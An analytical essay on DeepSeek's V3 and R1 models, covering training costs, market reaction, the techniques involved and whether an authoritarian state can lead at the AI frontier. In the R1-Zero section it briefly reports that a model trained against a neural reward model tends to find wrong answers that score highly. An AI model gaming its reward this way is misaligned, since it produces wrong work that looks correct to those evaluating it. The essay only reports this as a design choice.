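# DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as evidence on whether authoritarian China can reach the AI frontier

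## What DeepSeek released, what it cost and how markets reacted

The hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, in 2023. It released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and a second model, R1, on 20 January 2025. R1 writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Both models came close to the best American models of the time, and DeepSeek put the computing cost of training V3 at under $6 million. A week after R1's release, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

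The models surprised people largely because they came from China. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson divide institutions into inclusive ones, which spread economic and political power widely, and extractive ones, which concentrate it. They argue that top-down control hampers innovation. Rulers have reason to block new techniques, which ruin old businesses and can threaten their hold on power, and inventors have less reason to try when they cannot count on keeping their gains. Such a state can still grow fast for decades by adopting techniques developed elsewhere, as the Soviet Union did, but they expected China's growth to slow once it had caught up. A looser form of this belief was common in China too. The journalist Lily Yu, whose 2024 interview with Liang appears in translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, described a prevailing view that Americans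 excel at inventing technology ("0 to 1") and Chinese firms at building on it ("1 to 10").

A cheap, capable model from a one-party state therefore looked like a test. What it tests depends on which claim one has in mind, and there are at least three:

- Authoritarian states cannot come near the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models in existence at a given time and the research that produces them first.
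- They can follow but not lead. They can produce fast followers, which reproduce others' advances soon after they appear, but not the firms that make those advances. This is the version closest to Acemoglu and Robinson.
- They can lead, in which case the old argument fails, at least for AI.

One strong model is enough to disprove the claim that authoritarian states cannot come near the frontier. It is much weaker evidence about whether they can lead or only follow, because a follower's model and a leader's model can get the same test score.

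### A hedge fund's laboratory

Liang studied at Zhejiang University and co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2015, according to *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025). The fund used AI to predict market movements, which required chips. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters found, from High-Flyer's websites and its posts on the messaging service WeChat, that it had built two computing clusters with Nvidia's A100, then a leading AI chip. The first had 1,100 chips, cost 200 million yuan (about $28 million) and began work in 2020. The second, finished a year later, had around 10,000 chips and cost 1 billion yuan (about $138 million). The United States banned the export of A100s to China in September 2022, after both clusters were built.

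In 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would set up an independent research group to pursue artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks. That group became DeepSeek. Liang held 55% of High-Flyer and 99% of its voting rights when Baptista checked the corporate records, and ChinaTalk describes the fund as DeepSeek's only source of money. Outside investors had shown little interest because the company had no real business model. DeepSeek began with private capital and a stock of chips that predated the export ban.

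### V3 and R1

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, a design in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, of which the model uses 37 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). In each mixture-of-experts layer, the model picks 8 of 256 specialised sub-networks for each token, plus one that every token uses. Much of the saving in training comes from using so few parameters at a time, because the computation required grows with the parameters in use rather than the total. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

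The report puts V3 level with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on many tests. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, V3 scored 88.5, against 87.2 for GPT-4o and 88.3 for Claude. It did worse on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts in English, where it answered 24.9% of questions correctly, against 38.2% for GPT-4o.

R1 starts from V3's base model, the version that has finished its main training on text but has not yet learned to answer questions or reason at length. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and the training adjusts it towards those that score well. The company compared R1 with o1, which OpenAI had announced in September 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, reports that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition and o1 79.2%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 led by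 75.7% to 71.5%. The research group Epoch AI counted 11 tests with scores for both models and found o1 ahead on six. In *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, written for the group, Ege Erdil judged o1 probably a little better overall, because a laboratory that publishes its own scores tends to pick flattering tests.

DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model on their own machines and train it further. Its MIT licence, a standard software licence, lets people use, alter, redistribute and sell the model without paying DeepSeek or asking permission, as long as they keep the copyright notice. They can also use R1's answers to train another model, which is called distillation. DeepSeek did this itself, using about 800,000 examples to turn six smaller models from the Chinese Qwen and American Llama families into reasoning models. By September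 2025, users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

DeepSeek did not release its training data, so although outsiders could check within days what R1 could do, nobody could repeat the training to see what it cost. That is a large part of why the argument came to focus on cost.

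### What the training figures measure

DeepSeek calculates cost by multiplying GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. A GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour. The chip is the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with the American export rules of 2022. It computes as fast as the H100 sold elsewhere but has slower links between chips. "R1-Zero" in the table is a preliminary version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone.

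| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: training to answer and follow instructions | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: making the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
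| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

DeepSeek published the R1 figures only in September 2025, in the supplement to the paper's *Nature* version. The $294,000 figure is easy to misread because it covers only the step from V3's base model to R1. The computing bill for R1 from the start is about $5.87 million. Even the Scientific American article, a reprint of *Nature*'s own news report, puts R1's cost at $300,000 in its subheading, though its text adds the roughly $6 million for the base model.

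An independent check supports the hours DeepSeek reported for V3. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or roughly 3 × 10²⁴, operations. DeepSeek reports using 2,048 H800s for a little under two months. Epoch AI calculated that this cluster would have needed to run at only about 23% of its theoretical speed to finish in that time. That rate is low, so the reported hours look, if anything, high for the work done. Epoch AI found no sign that DeepSeek had understated them.

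In January 2025, before DeepSeek disclosed what R1 cost to train, Epoch AI guessed about $1 million, more than three times the figure DeepSeek later gave. Epoch said it was least certain about the number of answers generated at each training step, which it assumed was 65,536. The published paper gives 512. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, took the lack of computing figures in the original R1 paper as a sign that DeepSeek was hiding how many chips it had. That inference is weaker now that DeepSeek has reported that the two main training stages took 512 chips less than twelve days.

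The hours are probably about right, but people took them to cover more than they do. DeepSeek's own report states that the V3 figure includes only the official training run and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data" (an ablation is a test run that removes or changes one component to see what it contributes). The figure also excludes salaries. Part of V3's final stage of training used outputs from an earlier internal model in the R1 series, and the table doesn't list the cost of training that model. The R1 figures also omit the cost of DeepSeek's first trials of its method, which it ran on a smaller model using A100s.

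The $2 is an assumed rental price for an hour on an H800, and at $3 the same V3 run would cost $8.4 million. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, and an owner has to buy the chips before training starts and bear their cost even when they sit idle. A rental price is a fair way to charge one job for two months' use of a machine that lasts for years, but it doesn't show how much money a firm needs before it can attempt the job.

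### What the whole operation cost

Patel and colleagues tried to estimate that larger sum. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer together had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, which was made for the Chinese market. These included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million. These figures rely on SemiAnalysis's own model of where Nvidia's chips go. Patel and colleagues said they were more confident of a lower figure, that DeepSeek had spent over $500 million on hardware. The hedge fund also used the chips for trading, so not all of the money went into language models.

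Their figures allow a rough check on the rental price. At $1.6 billion for 50,000 chips, each chip with its share of a server costs $32,000. Buying the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would therefore cost about $65 million, more than ten times the price of the run.

A second figure of 50,000 drew more attention but has far less evidence behind it. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC in January 2025 that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s and kept quiet about them because they would breach American export controls. Baptista notes that Wang offered no evidence, and DeepSeek did not respond to the allegation. Patel and colleagues expressly rejected treating 50,000 Hopper chips as 50,000 H100s. ChinaTalk also gives a figure of 50,000 Hoppers, but credits it to Patel's "best guess", so it adds no independent support.

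Most of the confusion in early 2025 came from comparing the cost of DeepSeek's final training run with an American company's entire budget. V3's final run cost $5.6 million, several times less than the "$10s of millions" that Patel and colleagues give for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing power to train as V3 and did markedly worse on tests. At the company level, Meta planned to spend $65 billion on AI projects in 2025 alone, about forty times the $1.6 billion in servers that DeepSeek shared with its parent. Dividing Meta's budget by the cost of V3's final run gives a ratio of over ten thousand, but that ratio is meaningless because it compares a company's spending for a year with the cost of a single training run.

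Whatever DeepSeek's models cost, they exist and anyone can run them, so the claim that an authoritarian state cannot come near the frontier still fails. The costs help show how efficient DeepSeek was, and therefore whether its engineers had found techniques that others lacked.

### The selloff of 27 January 2025

The stock market reacted a month after DeepSeek published V3's cost and a week after it released R1. By then, DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's download chart. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell just under 17%, down $24.20 to $118.42. Reuters put the loss in market value at $593 billion (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*), while Bloomberg put it at $589 billion (*Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history*). Slightly different counts of Nvidia's shares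 would explain the gap. By either figure, it was at the time the largest one-day loss of value by any company in American stock market history, and more than double the previous record.

Investors who sold reasoned that if a good model needs so little computing power, AI companies might buy fewer chips, build fewer data centres and use less electricity. Shares in the power company Vistra fell by 28%. Some investors disagreed from the start. Daniel Morgan of Synovus Trust, which held almost a million Nvidia shares, called the selloff an over-reaction. Patel and colleagues reported within days that interest in DeepSeek's models was pushing up the rental price of Nvidia's chips.

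The optimists about demand turned out to be right. Nvidia was worth roughly $2.9 trillion at the close on 27 January 2025. By late August 2026 it was worth more than $5.4 trillion, after a quarter in which revenue and profit more than doubled (The Brussels Times, *Nvidia gains $360 billion in market value*, 2026). On 6 October it was at a record high (Bloomberg, *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value*, 2026).

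The selloff does not prove that China had caught up or taken the lead, though some people cite it as proof. Nvidia sells chips to AI laboratories, and its value tracks what investors expect them to buy. An American firm that announced the same savings would have raised the same fear about chip sales. The listed companies that competed with DeepSeek, or backed a competitor, fell less. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost 4.2% that day, and Microsoft, OpenAI's big investor, lost 2.1%. Those are large, varied businesses, so the comparison is loose, but their smaller losses suggest that investors had not decided American research was beaten.

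Nvidia's shares have since made larger moves for reasons that had little to do with AI research. In November 2026 they had a worse five days than in the DeepSeek crash. Ehsan (2026), in *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022*, attributed the fall to a board investigation into the chief executive, Jensen Huang, a report that billions of dollars' worth of chips had reached China, and bad inflation figures. By mid-month, after Huang had left, the company had lost about $1.8 trillion in market value from its October peak (Euronews, *What could Nvidia be worth without Jensen Huang?*, 2026). On 23 November it gained about $1 trillion in a single session (24/7 Wall St., *Nvidia adds $1.1 trillion in a single session, a stock market first*, 2026).

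## The case that DeepSeek did original frontier research

Those who argue that DeepSeek did original research emphasize how it built its models more than the models' test scores. They point to techniques that DeepSeek was the first to publish and that researchers elsewhere then adopted. They add that Liang set out to do this kind of work and said so before V3 and R1 existed.

### What Liang said beforehand

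Lily Yu interviewed Liang twice for Waves, an offshoot of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. The first interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), appeared in May 2023, the month DeepSeek got its name. The second followed in July 2024, two months after the company released V2, the model before V3.

In 2023 Liang said that a company could replicate a model from published papers and open code with a few training runs. Research, he said, takes many experiments and comparisons, so it needs more computing power and better people. He planned to do both, replicating GPT-4 while studying what nobody could yet explain about it. When asked for a commercial reason, he told Yu there probably wasn't one.

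By July 2024 he was using this to explain why Chinese AI lagged. In the interview that ChinaTalk translated, he said that people often put China a year or two behind the United States, but "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". China would always be a follower, he said, unless that changed.

Liang blamed this on habit. For thirty years, Chinese technology firms had made quick money from applications, left the underlying research to the West, and assumed that faster chips would arrive every 18 months without any effort on their part. Chinese firms had enough capital, he argued, since ByteDance and Tencent now earned large profits by world standards, but they lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people for research. When ChatGPT appeared, investors and big companies decided that the gap was too wide and turned to applications.

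His own answer was to hire young people and give them freedom. Nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas. Most were new graduates of top universities, doctoral students near the end of their degrees, or people a few years out. He had told Yu in 2023 that an experienced person will say without thinking how to do a job, while a newcomer has to work it out and may find a solution that fits the present. He also thought that innovation needs as little management as possible. DeepSeek's staff could use the training chips without asking permission, and managers put resources behind an idea once it showed promise. ChinaTalk's editors suggest that this could work in AI, though it might not in chipmaking, because a sharp person in their twenties can improve an algorithm without decades of industry experience.

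Liang was promoting his company, but he also conceded things that a promoter would normally leave out. He said V2 was "quite ordinary" by American standards and had surprised Silicon Valley because a Chinese company made it. He estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed four times the computing power of the world's best to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to weaker model design and training, and the other to the fact that their models learned less from the same data. He said money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the bans on exporting advanced chips to China were.

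The interviews prove that DeepSeek intended to do original research, but not that it succeeded. They also show that it presented itself as a research laboratory before R1 made it famous.

### A smaller memory for attention

Liang and Yu discussed multi-head latent attention more than any other technique. DeepSeek introduced it with V2 and kept it in V3. The idea came from a young researcher who had surveyed the existing forms of attention and wanted to design an alternative. Liang gave him a team, which took months to make the idea work.

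V3 is a transformer, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all large language models use. For each token, a transformer computes a *key* and a *value* in each of many parallel units called attention heads. To produce the next token, it compares a *query* with the keys of all the earlier tokens and blends their values according to how well each key matches. The system stores the keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. For long texts, they fill much of a chip's memory, which limits how many users the chip can serve at once.

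DeepSeek's method stores a compressed version. The model multiplies *h*, its internal representation of a token, by a matrix that shrinks it to a much shorter vector *c*:

*c* = *W*₁*h*

The system keeps *c*, along with a small extra key that records the token's position. Two more matrices turn *c* back into full keys and values during the attention calculation:

*k* = *W*₂*c* and *v* = *W*₃*c*

The model learns all three matrices in training, so the compression preserves the information that attention uses. According to Yu's article, the compression cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the standard method's. At 10%, the same memory would hold ten times as much text.

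Of all the techniques in V3, DeepSeek's change to attention has the best claim to be a new idea. Many models already used grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, so the AI researcher who told Yu that hardly anyone had successfully modified attention since its invention was overstating the case. DeepSeek's method also saves memory, but in a different way. Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical guides to language models, calls it a more invasive change than grouped-query attention but potentially more powerful. He considers it harder to build and run, but often the better choice for large models and long texts, because it can preserve more of the model's quality for the same saving in memory.

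### Keeping the experts busy

V3's specialised sub-networks, or experts, also build on older work. DeepSeek changed the usual design by making the experts smaller and more numerous and by adding a shared one. It then had to distribute tokens among them, because if a few experts receive most of the tokens early on, training can settle into using only those, leaving the chips that hold the others idle.

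Engineers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise. A large penalty makes the model worse because it pulls training away from the task of predicting text. DeepSeek moved the correction out of the objective. V3 scores how well each expert matches each token, and adds a bias to each expert's score when it chooses the eight experts. After every training step, the system lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones by a small fixed amount.

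Suppose one of the eight places is left, and the top two remaining experts score 0.62 and 0.60. If the higher-scoring expert has been overloaded and its bias has fallen to −0.03, its score counts as 0.59, and the token goes to the other expert. The bias affects only which expert is chosen. The weight given to the chosen expert's output still depends on its original score of 0.60, so the correction does not distort the calculation.

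DeepSeek's researchers had described this method in a separate paper earlier in 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the method gives better results than penalties alone. V3 relies mainly on the bias but keeps one extremely small penalty against very uneven use within a single text.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the more usual 16-bit ones. This saves memory and in theory doubles the speed of the main calculations. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values, so engineers normally rescale a whole table of numbers to make its largest entry just fit. If one entry is unusually large, the rescaling pushes all the others towards zero, and the differences between them are lost.

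V3's engineers scaled numbers in small groups, so that an extreme value reduces precision only within its own group. They used a separate scale for each run of 128 numbers in the signals passing through the network, and for each 128-by-128 block of the network's parameters. They also found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, which in one test produced errors of nearly 2%. To reduce these errors, they moved the running totals to a more precise part of the chip at short intervals. They kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention, at higher precision throughout.

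To check the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both 8-bit and 16-bit formats on about a trillion tokens. The training error of the 8-bit versions stayed within 0.25% of that of the 16-bit versions, a difference no larger than chance variation between runs.

DeepSeek's 8-bit training extended earlier work. The company's report cites several earlier papers on the method, and Nvidia had already announced support for small-group scaling in its next generation of chips. DeepSeek claims to have been the first to show that 8-bit training works on an extremely large model. That may be true of published work, but companies that keep their training methods secret could have done it earlier. V3 was also trained to predict more than one token ahead, a method DeepSeek adapted from a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues.

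The engineers also had to work around the H800's slow connections. With the experts spread over many machines, the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that sends the data for one batch of text while the chips calculate on another. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four machines. Together, these measures hid nearly all of the delay. The export rules that Liang had complained about thus helped to shape the research.

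Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, treat this joint design of algorithms, software and hardware as an innovation alongside the new attention method. The fourfold gap that Liang described in 2024 was in efficiency, and this kind of work closes such gaps, even if a sceptic could call much of it good engineering. Five months later V3 beat Meta's Llama 3 70B with about half the computing power. This shows that a Chinese laboratory had passed a leading American one on efficiency, but not that the gap had gone, because Llama was not the most efficient American model.

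### R1-Zero and learning without worked examples

The strongest evidence for originality is R1-Zero, the preliminary version of R1. Laboratories had usually taught models to reason by showing them worked solutions that people had written or selected. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that such examples hold a model back, because people leave out steps such as checking their work and starting again. They therefore applied reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, with no worked examples at that stage.

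DeepSeek's researchers gave the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a single numerical answer and coding tasks with test cases. They instructed it to write out its reasoning and then its answer, each between set markers. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for using the markers properly, but the researchers did not score whether its reasoning was sound. They also chose not to use a second neural network to score the answers, because over a long training run a model tends to find wrong answers that such a network scores highly.

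To turn rewards into training, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation, which its researcher Junxiao Song had proposed for earlier work on mathematics. It simplifies proximal policy optimisation, an older method that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. The older method needs a second model, usually about as large as the one in training, to estimate how good an answer to expect. DeepSeek's version drops that model and compares the answers with one another. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and answer *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, gets the score

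*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers. Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct, and count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The training then makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once. A correct answer scores higher when fewer of the others are correct, reaching about +3.87 if it is the only one.

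If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from it. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who reviewed the research for *Nature*, made this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. The method needs a base model that already guesses right some of the time, and V3's did. This stage of R1-Zero's training used no worked examples, but V3's base model had already trained on a great deal of mathematics and code from the web, including solutions with their steps.

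The model generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps, each of which used 32 questions. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), published in *Nature*, reports that accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The paper's January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, gave the final figure as 71.0%. Accuracy in the published run jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length, which may explain the difference.

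The answers also grew much longer during training, though the training did not reward length, and the model began to recheck its own steps. At one point it suddenly used the word "wait" more often, which DeepSeek's researchers took as a sign that it had taught itself to reflect. Kambhampati is doubtful. The training rewards every token in a correct answer, including those in dead ends, so the written steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer. He also warns that a model can do well on a fixed test by remembering answers from the web. Memory alone does not easily explain a score that rose from 15.6%, although reinforcement learning could also bring out answers the model partly remembers.

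R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added several thousand worked examples, more fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues report scores for both models, which show the effect of these additions.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 mathematics | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Chinese school mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 78.8 |
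| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

The extra stages made R1 far more useful as an assistant but added little to its performance in mathematics and science, where R1-Zero did better on two tests. ARC Prize, an outside organisation that tests AI systems on abstract puzzles, also found little difference between the models. R1-Zero solved 14% of one set and R1 solved 15%. ARC Prize's analyst considered the separate release of R1-Zero the most interesting thing DeepSeek had done.

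In its R1 preprint, DeepSeek credited OpenAI's o1 as the first model to get better results by reasoning at greater length. But OpenAI had not published how it trained o1, so DeepSeek could not simply copy the method. DeepSeek claimed that its own work was the first *open* research to show that reinforcement learning alone could produce such reasoning.

### Peer review and influence

*Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, and R1 appears to be the first major language model to go through peer review. The referees got DeepSeek to add technical detail, describe its training data more fully and tone down language that made the model sound human. Kambhampati said the company "basically showed its hand" by submitting to review. But referees judge a paper's methods and evidence, and do not normally repeat a training run of this size.

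Other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work are a better test. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, another referee, told Scientific American that these attempts suggest DeepSeek's recipe is probably good enough without examples copied from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denies copying any. Tunstall thought the evidence was by then fairly clear that reinforcement learning alone can give very high performance.

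Researchers outside China also built on the method. Huan Sun of Ohio State University said that almost all the 2025 work on reinforcement learning in language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another". Tunstall described researchers applying R1's methods to existing models and extending them beyond mathematics and coding, and said R1 had "kick-started a revolution". These are the impressions of two well-placed people rather than a count of papers, and Sun's "might" means that some of the work could have happened without R1.

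The 2024 praise for V2 is weaker than Yu's article makes it seem. She quotes a SemiAnalysis analyst who called the V2 paper possibly the best of the year. A second English translation of the interview gives the analyst's full remark, which praises the paper for the information and details it shared. Yu also reports that Andrew Carr, formerly of OpenAI, used V2's training set-up for his own models, but the second translator marks that claim as unsourced.

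The evidence that DeepSeek influenced other developers and researchers is strongest for R1 and for published research. The leading American companies rarely describe how they train their models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those companies learned from DeepSeek or had already found the same methods.

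## The case that DeepSeek was a fast follower

People who call DeepSeek a fast follower claim that it matched capabilities others had already achieved. They can still accept that its engineers were good and its papers useful. Following fast can also be a good strategy. Gordon (2025), in *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley’s AI lead*, lists solar panels, wind turbines and electric cars among the industries in which it took China to parity or dominance.

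### OpenAI got there first

OpenAI showed o1 in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek therefore already knew that a language model becomes much better at mathematics and coding if it learns to reason at length, which OpenAI had needed to find out for itself. A laboratory that knows this can commit its chips and staff with less fear that the approach will fail. By the time R1 matched o1, OpenAI had also announced o3, a stronger successor.

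The table gives scores from *DeepSeek-R1* on eight tests. All are percentages except the Codeforces rating.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
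| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek tested R1 itself but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. The two companies may have run the tests differently, so small gaps between the scores mean little. R1's lead on AIME 2024, for example, is less than a fifth of one problem out of 30, while the large gaps on other tests all favour o1.

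R1 matched o1 on the kinds of problem that DeepSeek had used for reinforcement learning. It trailed o1 on obscure facts, where V3 had already trailed GPT-4o, and on code editing, where DeepSeek says it had little suitable training data. R1 did better on Chatbot Arena, an outside site where people choose between the answers of two unnamed models. On 24 January 2025, it shared first place there with o1 and a Google model in a ranking that adjusts for style.

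The best reply to the argument that OpenAI came first is that OpenAI had shown what o1 could do but not how it was built. Researchers elsewhere had tried scoring each step of a model's reasoning, searching through branching sets of possible steps, and using reinforcement learning, but according to DeepSeek's preprint, none of this published work had matched o1. Mark Chen, a senior researcher at OpenAI who had no commercial reason to be generous, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

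Every other laboratory had the same four months' notice of o1. The policy researcher Dean Ball, in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* (2025), counts R1 as the first model to match o1 publicly, before any from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Ball thought the breakthrough behind o1 was probably quite simple, which would explain how a good team could rediscover it so quickly.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that R1 "essentially replicates" o1 and was much less interesting than V3. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so for a short time any company with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model cheaply. He expected that to end once companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on reinforcement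 learning.

That explains why R1 was within DeepSeek's reach, but Amodei's essay never mentions R1-Zero. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, found the omission strange and asked whether the big laboratories already knew what R1-Zero showed. They may have, but none had published it, so DeepSeek had to work out its own method. OpenAI clearly had the capability first, but it is much less clear that it had the method first.

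### American methods

Daron Acemoglu, whose theory DeepSeek's success seemed to challenge, wrote of DeepSeek in the Taipei Times in February 2025 that "all its basic methods were pioneered in the US." Academic researchers had developed mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning decades earlier. American technology companies had introduced the transformer, distillation and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps. Acemoglu credited DeepSeek with an engineering success because it had combined these methods more effectively than American companies had. He wrote that it remained to be seen whether Chinese firms could invent breakthrough techniques.

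If relying on other people's basic methods makes a company a follower, almost every AI company is a follower, including OpenAI when it released ChatGPT. OpenAI built ChatGPT on Google's transformer, and o1 from the transformer, reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning, all of which existed before o1. Anthropic's Claude models build on much the same methods.

But the argument is stronger when applied to countries, which is what Acemoglu was comparing. OpenAI borrowed from Google, but both are American, so the United States as a whole passes the test that China failed in early 2025.

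Even so, the origin of a model's methods is slow to reflect a country's progress. The transformer dates from 2017, so a model built on it in 2025 relies on American work wherever it was made. A country that starts late will keep using foreign methods for years after its own researchers begin adding important ones. A better guide to whether it is still only following is what those researchers have added recently and whether others use it. DeepSeek's attention method and R1-Zero both count in its favour. Neither changed the field as much as the transformer did, so that part of Acemoglu's argument still holds.

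### Was V3 cheaper than the trend?

Amodei considered V3 "the real innovation" of the two models but said its low cost was unsurprising. AI companies constantly find ways to get the same performance from less computing, and he guessed that this cuts the cost of any given level of performance about fourfold a year.

Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before the essay. At that rate, an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. V3 was not as good, and Amodei put the shortfall at a factor of two: even without any progress, a model of V3's quality would have cost half as much as Sonnet. Multiplying the two factors gives

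4 × 2 = 8

By this estimate, V3 would be exactly on trend if it cost an eighth as much as Sonnet. Amodei said only that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", and concluded that V3, at under $6 million, was on trend at best.

The factor of eight assumes a full year of progress. Yet Amodei dates V3's training to November and December 2024, and describes V3 as close to American models seven to ten months older. If costs fall by a factor of *r* each year, then after *m* months V3 should have been cheaper than Sonnet by a factor of

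2 × *r*^(*m*/12)

With *r* = 4, the expected cost reduction is 4.5-fold after seven months and 6.3-fold after ten. V3's training run cost $5.576 million, so it was on trend if Sonnet cost between $25 million and $35 million. If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 cost about a ninth as much and beat the trend.

The fourfold rate is also uncertain. Amodei's former team at OpenAI estimated 1.68-fold a year in 2020. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year, though it measured the price of running models rather than training them. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, estimated how fast the cost of matching an existing level of performance falls. Its method gave a range of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, and its author's overall estimate was 20-fold. The table applies each rate over seven to ten months and keeps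 Amodei's factor of two.

| Yearly fall in cost | How many times cheaper V3 should have been | What Sonnet cost if V3 was on trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68-fold | 2.7 to 3.1 | $15–17 million |
| 3-fold | 3.8 to 5.0 | $21–28 million |
| 4-fold | 4.5 to 6.3 | $25–35 million |
| 20-fold | 11 to 24 | $64–135 million |

If Sonnet cost, say, $40 million, V3 was cheaper than the trend implies at the three lower rates and much more expensive at the highest. Amodei's conclusion depends on a cost that Anthropic has not disclosed and a rate for which estimates differ more than tenfold.

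V3's apparent lag also depends on which Claude one compares it with. Amodei's dates fit the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024, but DeepSeek's published scores are for the version Anthropic released on 22 October, two months before V3. V3 scored higher than that version on AIME 2024 (39.2% to 16.0%) and lower on SWE-bench Verified (42.0% to 50.8%). The SWE-bench result supports Amodei's remark that Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding, but V3 was not seven months behind in mathematics.

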